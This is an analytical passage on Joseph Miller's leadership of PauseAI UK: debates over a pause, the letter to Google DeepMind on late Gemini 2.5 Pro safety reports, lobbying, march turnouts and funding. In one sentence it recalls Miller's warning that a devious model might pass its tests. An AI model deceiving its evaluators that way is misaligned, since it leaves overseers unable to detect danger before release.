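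In February 2026, before PauseAI UK marched with Pull the Plug, a group focused on AI's current harms, Miller wrote that most people in AI safety favour broad coalitions in theory but have misgivings when they meet real partners. He was excited about the alliance, but had kept some separation by giving PauseAI UK its own sign-up page and its own demands about slowing frontier AI.

Rudolf's fear of the public was still common more than two years later. Katja Grace, who has led large surveys of AI researchers, wrote in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that some people around her treated the public as a "wild and crazy god" that campaigners might awaken. She thought that involving the public was not very dangerous.

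### Would a pause make things worse?

Some critics shared Miller's fears but thought that a pause would increase the danger. One commenter considered the large companies' work dangerous but said that governments could see and regulate it. Anyone with a computer, however, might discover a much more efficient way to train AI and set off runaway self-improvement at home. The commenter believed that only advanced systems from the large companies could guard against this, so a pause would leave everyone exposed for longer.

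Another commenter answered that GPT-4 had cost about $100 million to train and still could not improve itself in this way. Training even that model on a typical hobbyist's budget would require methods 1,000 to 10,000 times more efficient, and thousands of experts were already looking for such improvements. The commenter also questioned whether a large company would be much better than a hobbyist at making a superintelligent system safe. The objection holds only if hobbyists are close to a breakthrough and companies are far better at controlling one. Neither looks likely, though the gap in cost will shrink as training methods improve.

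A later objection was that companies were making progress by giving models more computing power when they answer questions, which a limit on training would not cover. This affects how a treaty should be worded more than whether one is needed, because both kinds of progress require large numbers of AI chips, and Miller's enforcement plan relies on controlling the chip supply.

Other critics think the benefits of AI are too great to put at risk. *Why I'm not doing PauseAI*, titled in reply to Miller's, acknowledges many dangers but starts from the view that continued progress, even acceleration, is in everyone's interest. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that a pause would probably become permanent, because investment drives much of the current progress and the effort may be very hard to restart once investors lose confidence. This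 objection should trouble Miller more than most, because he wants the benefits of safe superhuman AI and a permanent halt would lose them. Grace answers that people are unlikely to forget about such a valuable technology, which seems right over the long periods that matter to Miller.

By November 2026, much of the debate among people worried about AI was over who should stop first. The blogger Scott Alexander had criticised campaigners who focus on persuading companies to stop on their own, though he still supports advocacy for a global pause, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defended a limited unilateral pause in which one company stops its research on more capable models, moves the staff to safety and products, and resumes if nobody follows. Miller's 2024 advice to Anthropic,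 that it could campaign for a worldwide pause while still competing, is compatible with Alexander's position.

### After GPT-5 and GPT-6

OpenAI has since released GPT-5 and GPT-6. In the essay, Miller had asked how to stop GPT-6 "from being created at all", and by that standard the plan failed. He could fairly reply that he had described the 2024 protests as a way to build momentum for later. But he had also warned, using GPT-6 as his example, that the public might react too late.

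The lack of a catastrophe is almost no evidence for or against his estimate for GPT-5. If the risk was 1 in 10,000, the world had a 99.99% chance of surviving, and if it was 1%, as one of his readers thought, the chance was 99%. Someone who considered those two figures equally likely before the release should now give the lower one a probability of about 50.2%.

In October 2025, Miller ran a poll on the Effective Altruism Forum about whether protests for a pause, a stop or a slowdown had been good for the world, bad for it or of negligible effect. The votes were to settle a prediction market, in which people bet on the answer. A poll of forum readers can measure the reputation of protest among people interested in AI safety, but it can't show whether any company or government changed course.

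Miller demands less in his 2026 essay for Elon University, which opens with Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who killed himself in February 2024 after ten months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. Miller argues that nobody at the company wanted this, and that developers who can't reliably prevent it have little hope of controlling systems more capable than any human. He cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,000 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5%, 500 times the risk he had been willing to accept from a single model. He writes that "we must not accept this level of risk".

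In the essay, Miller wants the law to require companies to submit frontier models to safety researchers, with enough time for testing before release, but he doesn't explicitly call for a pause. He complains that neither Britain nor the United States can legally make a company halt a release when a government institute finds a serious danger. Mandatory testing is easier to defend to a general audience than a worldwide halt, and it could catch many faults in products like Character.AI's. It would do less about the dangers he described in 2024, when he warned that a devious model might pass its tests and that the point of no return might come before anyone had released it.

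## What has PauseAI UK done under his direction?

One of PauseAI UK's first campaigns under Miller was about testing new AI models before release, an issue he later chose for his Elon University essay. In *One Year of PauseAI UK*, his June 2026 review, he counts the campaign among the chapter's main achievements, along with two conferences for PauseAI's organisers, a conference in the European Parliament and helping to organise what he calls the largest AI protest in the world. He writes that a year earlier, the chapter's biggest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people, and the chapter had no links with prominent politicians or scientists.

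The review was also a fundraising appeal, so Miller had a reason to present the year well. For example, he lists the European Parliament event separately from the second organisers' conference, although it was the conference's last day. But he answered sceptical questions frankly in the comments, and many of the most useful figures come from those answers. He called the questioner Michael, who was probably Michaël Trazzi, whose documentary PauseAI UK had shown in Parliament.

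### The campaign against Google DeepMind

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Google and other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks, and to disclose whether outside bodies such as government institutes had helped test them, according to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*.

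Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer explains how it built and tested a model. Three weeks later it published a six-page card, which one AI governance expert called "meager". A longer report followed in late June. Google had called the first release a preview and said a detailed report would come with the final version, so the dispute was partly about when a model counts as released.

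PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office that June. More than 100 people signed up and about 75 came, by Michael's count. PauseCon London had brought in about 60 volunteers from around the world that month, so they may have made up much of the crowd. Miller deliberately schedules protests around the same time as conferences or talks. He finds it easier to get people to sign up for those, and then invites them to the protest.

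In August PauseAI published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Sixty British lawmakers had signed it at its launch, and Miller later put the total at 63. The signatories called Google's delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to publish safety evaluations of future models on a fixed timetable. They also wanted it to name each model's outside testers and say exactly when the tests took place. One of them, Lord Browne of Ladyton, warned of a dangerous race if companies like Google treated their commitments as optional.

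Google DeepMind told Nolan that it was keeping its commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, including by AISI, with Gemini 2.5 "no exception". That left open whether AISI had tested the model before the public could use it. Miller says TIME, which broke the story of the letter, established that AISI had no access to the model before deployment.

Google gave AISI pre-deployment access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, a couple of months after the letter. Miller introduces this with the word "notably", which implies that the letter had an effect. It may have, but he cites no statement from Google or AISI that it did. Other critics had been complaining about Gemini 2.5 Pro since the spring, and Google may have planned to give AISI access anyway. It would also help to know whether AISI usually received Google's earlier models before release, in which case Google was only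 returning to its normal practice.

The signatories' demands, as Nolan reports them, were also mostly about disclosure. A company could give AISI early access to every model and still publish its safety reports late, so AISI's access to Gemini 3 Pro does not show that Google accepted the demands. The letter's clearest achievements were press coverage, a public reply from Google and a list of sympathetic politicians.

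### Parliament and Brussels

Several of the MPs who signed the letter spoke that December in a debate on AI safety, which PauseAI UK had proposed and helped organise. It took place in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where MPs can question a minister but cannot change the law. PauseAI UK sent every MP a memo beforehand and drafted some of the speeches. When Michael asked how many MPs had used its material, Miller named Ben Lake, Iqbal Mohamed and Shockat Adam.

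Of the three MPs, Mohamed worked most closely with PauseAI UK. He asked it for advice before putting oral questions to the government, and tabled one of its proposed amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. One change PauseAI UK wanted would create a way to tell AISI about cyberattacks that use AI in novel ways. Tabling an amendment is better evidence of the group's influence than signing a letter. But none of the three MPs had been elected for Labour, the governing party, so an amendment from them had little chance without the government's support. In June 2026 Miller was still asking other MPs to co-sign the amendment.

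In October 2025 the chapter screened Trazzi's documentary about SB 1047, a proposed Californian AI safety law, to a small audience. When questioned, Miller said that two MPs, one member of the House of Lords and four or five parliamentary staff had come. He also wrote that the screening had helped to inform MPs and peers about what a British AI bill might contain. PauseAI made it the top item in its November newsletter, *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament*.

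PauseAI UK ran the second PauseCon in Brussels in February 2026, again on behalf of PauseAI Global. A volunteer inspired by the London conference initiated and funded it. After two days of training, the organisers held a public conference in the European Parliament. The speakers included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Brando Benifei, one of the main architects of the European Union's AI Act. Benifei argued that the code of practice under the Act could be extended to AI systems that companies use internally. This is close to Miller's 2024 warning about unreleased models. Several participants later met their own members of the European Parliament, but Miller reports no change in policy.

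### Marching with Pull the Plug

On 28 February 2026, PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with AI's existing harms, led a march from OpenAI's London office past Google's and Meta's. PauseAI's marchers wanted the heads of AI companies to support a pause publicly, as Hassabis had done in principle. They also complained that the British government had promised to prioritise AI safety but had not even held a consultation on new laws.

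Miller estimated the turnout at about 300 and Pull the Plug at 500, while a volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) described marching with "thousands of other people". Miller's figure is the most believable because he explained its weaknesses. He said that he was estimating the largest number present at one time, that people came and went, and that the crowd was too big to see all at once.

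The two groups recruited separately. PauseAI's sign-up page, hosted by Miller and his deputy, Matilda da Rui, was titled "March Against the Machines" when 24 people had registered and "AI Safety March" when 92 had, so PauseAI probably dropped the shared name during recruitment. Another form, *March Against The Machines*, focused instead on how AI was already changing the way people in Britain work, write and think. In its press release, PauseAI described each group's aims separately and presented the demand for a global pause as its own alone.

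In his review, Miller explains why he wanted this separation. He presents PauseAI UK as a movement about human-level and superhuman AI because he thinks those risks are the most severe and expects people who start worrying about them to search for a group like his. He believes this will let it grow faster than groups focused on current harms. He also worries that a movement whose members only partly understand the danger might drift towards weaker demands, and he thinks the name PauseAI protects against this. He still welcomes people who worry mainly about jobs or autonomous weapons, and calls those concerns a stepping stone towards confronting extinction.

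Transformer reported that Maxime Fournes, who heads PauseAI Global, told the crowd on the day that people with very different concerns had all reached the same conclusion, "slow down". That somewhat overstated the coalition's agreement. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, which recruited for another march that winter, called for democratic oversight and regulation but did not mention a pause.

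The February alliance produced one large joint march but no lasting joint campaign, and by November the groups were marching separately. PauseAI UK marched from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street on 21 November 2026. Two weeks later, Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion led hundreds of people along a similar route, with data centres and their energy use among the main complaints, Mills reported in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (2026).

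### Two routes to a pause

In the review, Miller proposes an international agency that would decide when developers may build more powerful AI. Once researchers know how to make a superhuman system safe, the agency would also control any such system before its deployment and could use it to enforce the agreement. This would give one institution extraordinary power, and his main check on it is the veto for groups of countries.

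He describes two ways PauseAI UK might help bring about a pause. The first is to become a lobby as persistent as the American sugar industry's. He imagines 10,000 dedicated volunteers, with 20 in each constituency who email their MP and turn up together to meetings. They would press for an AI bill, and after a serious AI accident they would contact every major newspaper and protest outside Downing Street every day until the prime minister opened negotiations. Britain has 650 constituencies, so 20 volunteers in each would require 13,000 people rather than 10,000.

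In June 2026 the chapter was far from either figure. Miller counted about 20 volunteers who gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 people who would come to events fairly reliably when asked. He put the chance of reaching 10,000 before AI transforms the world at about 20% with his existing staff and funding, and around 50% with ten staff. He also relaxed the criterion to count anyone who gave five hours a month, including time at protests.

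The second route is a mass movement. Protests keep growing as AI improves, until an AI catastrophe that falls short of extinction makes millions of people fear for their lives. PauseAI UK then calls a march in Westminster, a million people come, and the prime minister has to respond.

Michael tried to estimate how likely this was. He gave a 50% chance that protests would keep doubling, a 10% chance of a big enough shock and a 10% chance that the government would act:

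0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5%

Miller objected that the last two events are connected, because a government is much more likely to act after a catastrophe. He put the chance of a shock at 30% and called the chance of government action after one "fairly high". If that means 50%, the combined probability rises to 7.5%. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how politicians would behave in a crisis, and PauseAI UK's record so far gives little evidence of that.

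Lobbying needs far fewer people and can produce smaller results along the way. With only about 20 regular volunteers, PauseAI UK found an MP to table its amendment. It has also started a campaign for a law making AI developers liable for harm, which Miller considers the most useful legislation Britain could realistically pass in the short term.

### Does attendance double every seven months?

In the review, Miller wrote that attendance at the chapter's protests had been growing "(very) roughly" exponentially, doubling about every seven months. Michael pointed out that turnout was flat between November 2023 and May 2024 and dipped in February 2025. He also thought it misleading to count the whole crowd in February 2026, since about half had come with Pull the Plug. Miller agreed that these points were "basically valid" and said he hadn't meant the seven-month figure to be precise. He defended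 only the broader claim that the protests were growing at an accelerating rate. He also thought 150 was too low for PauseAI's share of the February 2026 crowd, because many marchers supported both groups.

Miller expects advances in AI to bring in most new supporters. He pictures the amount of evidence people need before they worry about superhuman AI as a bell curve. As AI improves, more people see enough evidence to worry. For their number to keep doubling at a steady rate, the evidence has to mount faster and faster, because each equal step in evidence raises the number by a smaller percentage. Miller expects the evidence to accelerate in this way because he thinks AI is improving exponentially.

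But he also gave Michael a simpler explanation for the size of protests, saying that attendance is "always strongly correlated with the work spent organising". Most of the growth came after he began working on PauseAI UK nearly full time, and the chapter later gained a deputy director. If organising effort drives attendance, attendance will keep growing only if the effort does too, which requires money and volunteers.

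Taken literally, the estimate gives this formula for a protest held some months after the February march:

attendance = 300 × 2^(months ÷ 7)

The November march took place just under nine months later, so the formula gives about 710 people. Reaching a million marchers would take almost twelve doublings, or nearly seven years, which means late 2032. Miller's mass movement would need a sudden shock to form sooner.

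### The shock of September 2026

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could wipe out humanity in the near future. His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026). News of AI agents hacking companies added to the alarm.

PauseAI responded with an emergency protest outside Downing Street, held on 15 September according to Foot and the following day according to IBTimes UK. One of the organisers was Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student who had put her degree on hold to work against the risk of extinction. Ginnia Cheng interviewed her for Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*. Miller told Foot that without a pause, a 10% chance of extinction was "somewhat optimistic". Foot reported that tens of thousands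 of people had joined the campaign in recent days. Miller said growth had been fairly steady for three years, but "suddenly last week it has all completely changed".

Two months later PauseAI UK held its March Against AI Extinction. Close to 1,000 people, most of them young, marched to Downing Street to demand an international treaty to temporarily stop training the most advanced models, according to *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* in the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS. One marcher compared the idea to the worldwide ban on the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Mills also puts the turnout at around 1,000 and adds that PauseAI called the march its largest rally so far. Neither source cites an independent count.

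The result beat both the 710 that the formula predicts and the target in Miller's review, a protest at least twice as large as February's. How fast attendance grew depends on which February figure is the starting point:

| February 2026 attendance | Where the figure comes from | Doubling time implied by 1,000 in November |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | Michael's estimate of PauseAI's share | 3.2 months |
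| 300 | Miller's estimate of the whole march | 5.0 months |
| 500 | Pull the Plug's estimate of the whole march | 8.7 months |

PauseAI UK organised the November march without Pull the Plug, so the fairest starting point for measuring growth is probably between 150 and 300 people. From that starting point, attendance grew faster than Miller had estimated. This doesn't confirm the trend, though, because the September surge came in between.

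The march is more useful as a test of what a shock can do, and the result is less encouraging for Miller. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000 new supporters, the marchers were no more than 5% of that number, even if every marcher was a new recruit. Many supporters presumably live far from London, and signing up online takes far less effort than travelling to a march. But at that rate, a march of a million would require 20 million sign-ups, nearly a third of the British population. A catastrophe might well bring out a larger share of supporters than a resignation and a warning did.

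Miller's review lists MIT Technology Review, The Independent and The Wall Street Journal among the outlets that covered the February march. The November march drew a larger crowd but seems to have received less attention from major outlets, although CiudadCCS quotes a marcher who had spoken to international media.

The government's language has changed more than the law. On the Tuesday of that week in September, Louise Haigh, the prime minister's deputy, told a trade union conference that ministers needed to "heed the warnings" and were ready to work with other countries. She was responding to alarm that had spread far beyond PauseAI, so PauseAI UK can't claim much of the credit. A month later, the House of Commons Library noted that Britain still had no law specifically regulating AI.

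### Staff and money

PauseAI UK's staff and activities cost about £100,000 a year. PauseAI Global had paid for all of it, but the newly separate national chapters were to raise their own money. PauseAI Global's funding was due to end in June 2026, and Miller had nothing to replace it when he published his review that month. Later in June he said individual donors had given about £5,000 since the review, enough to run the chapter for roughly 18 days.

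The chapter evidently survived, since it organised the November march. It is unclear who has funded it since July, or whether Miller and da Rui have kept their full salaries. The supporters who joined in September may have helped, but no figures for their donations are available.

Miller told potential donors that PauseAI would continue in some form with or without their money. He thought they should ask how much larger its protests would be with funding, or whether another group could organise bigger ones with the same money. As evidence for his own chapter, he pointed out that London had consistently had the largest AI protests of any city since 2023, but he conceded that there were "a million confounders".
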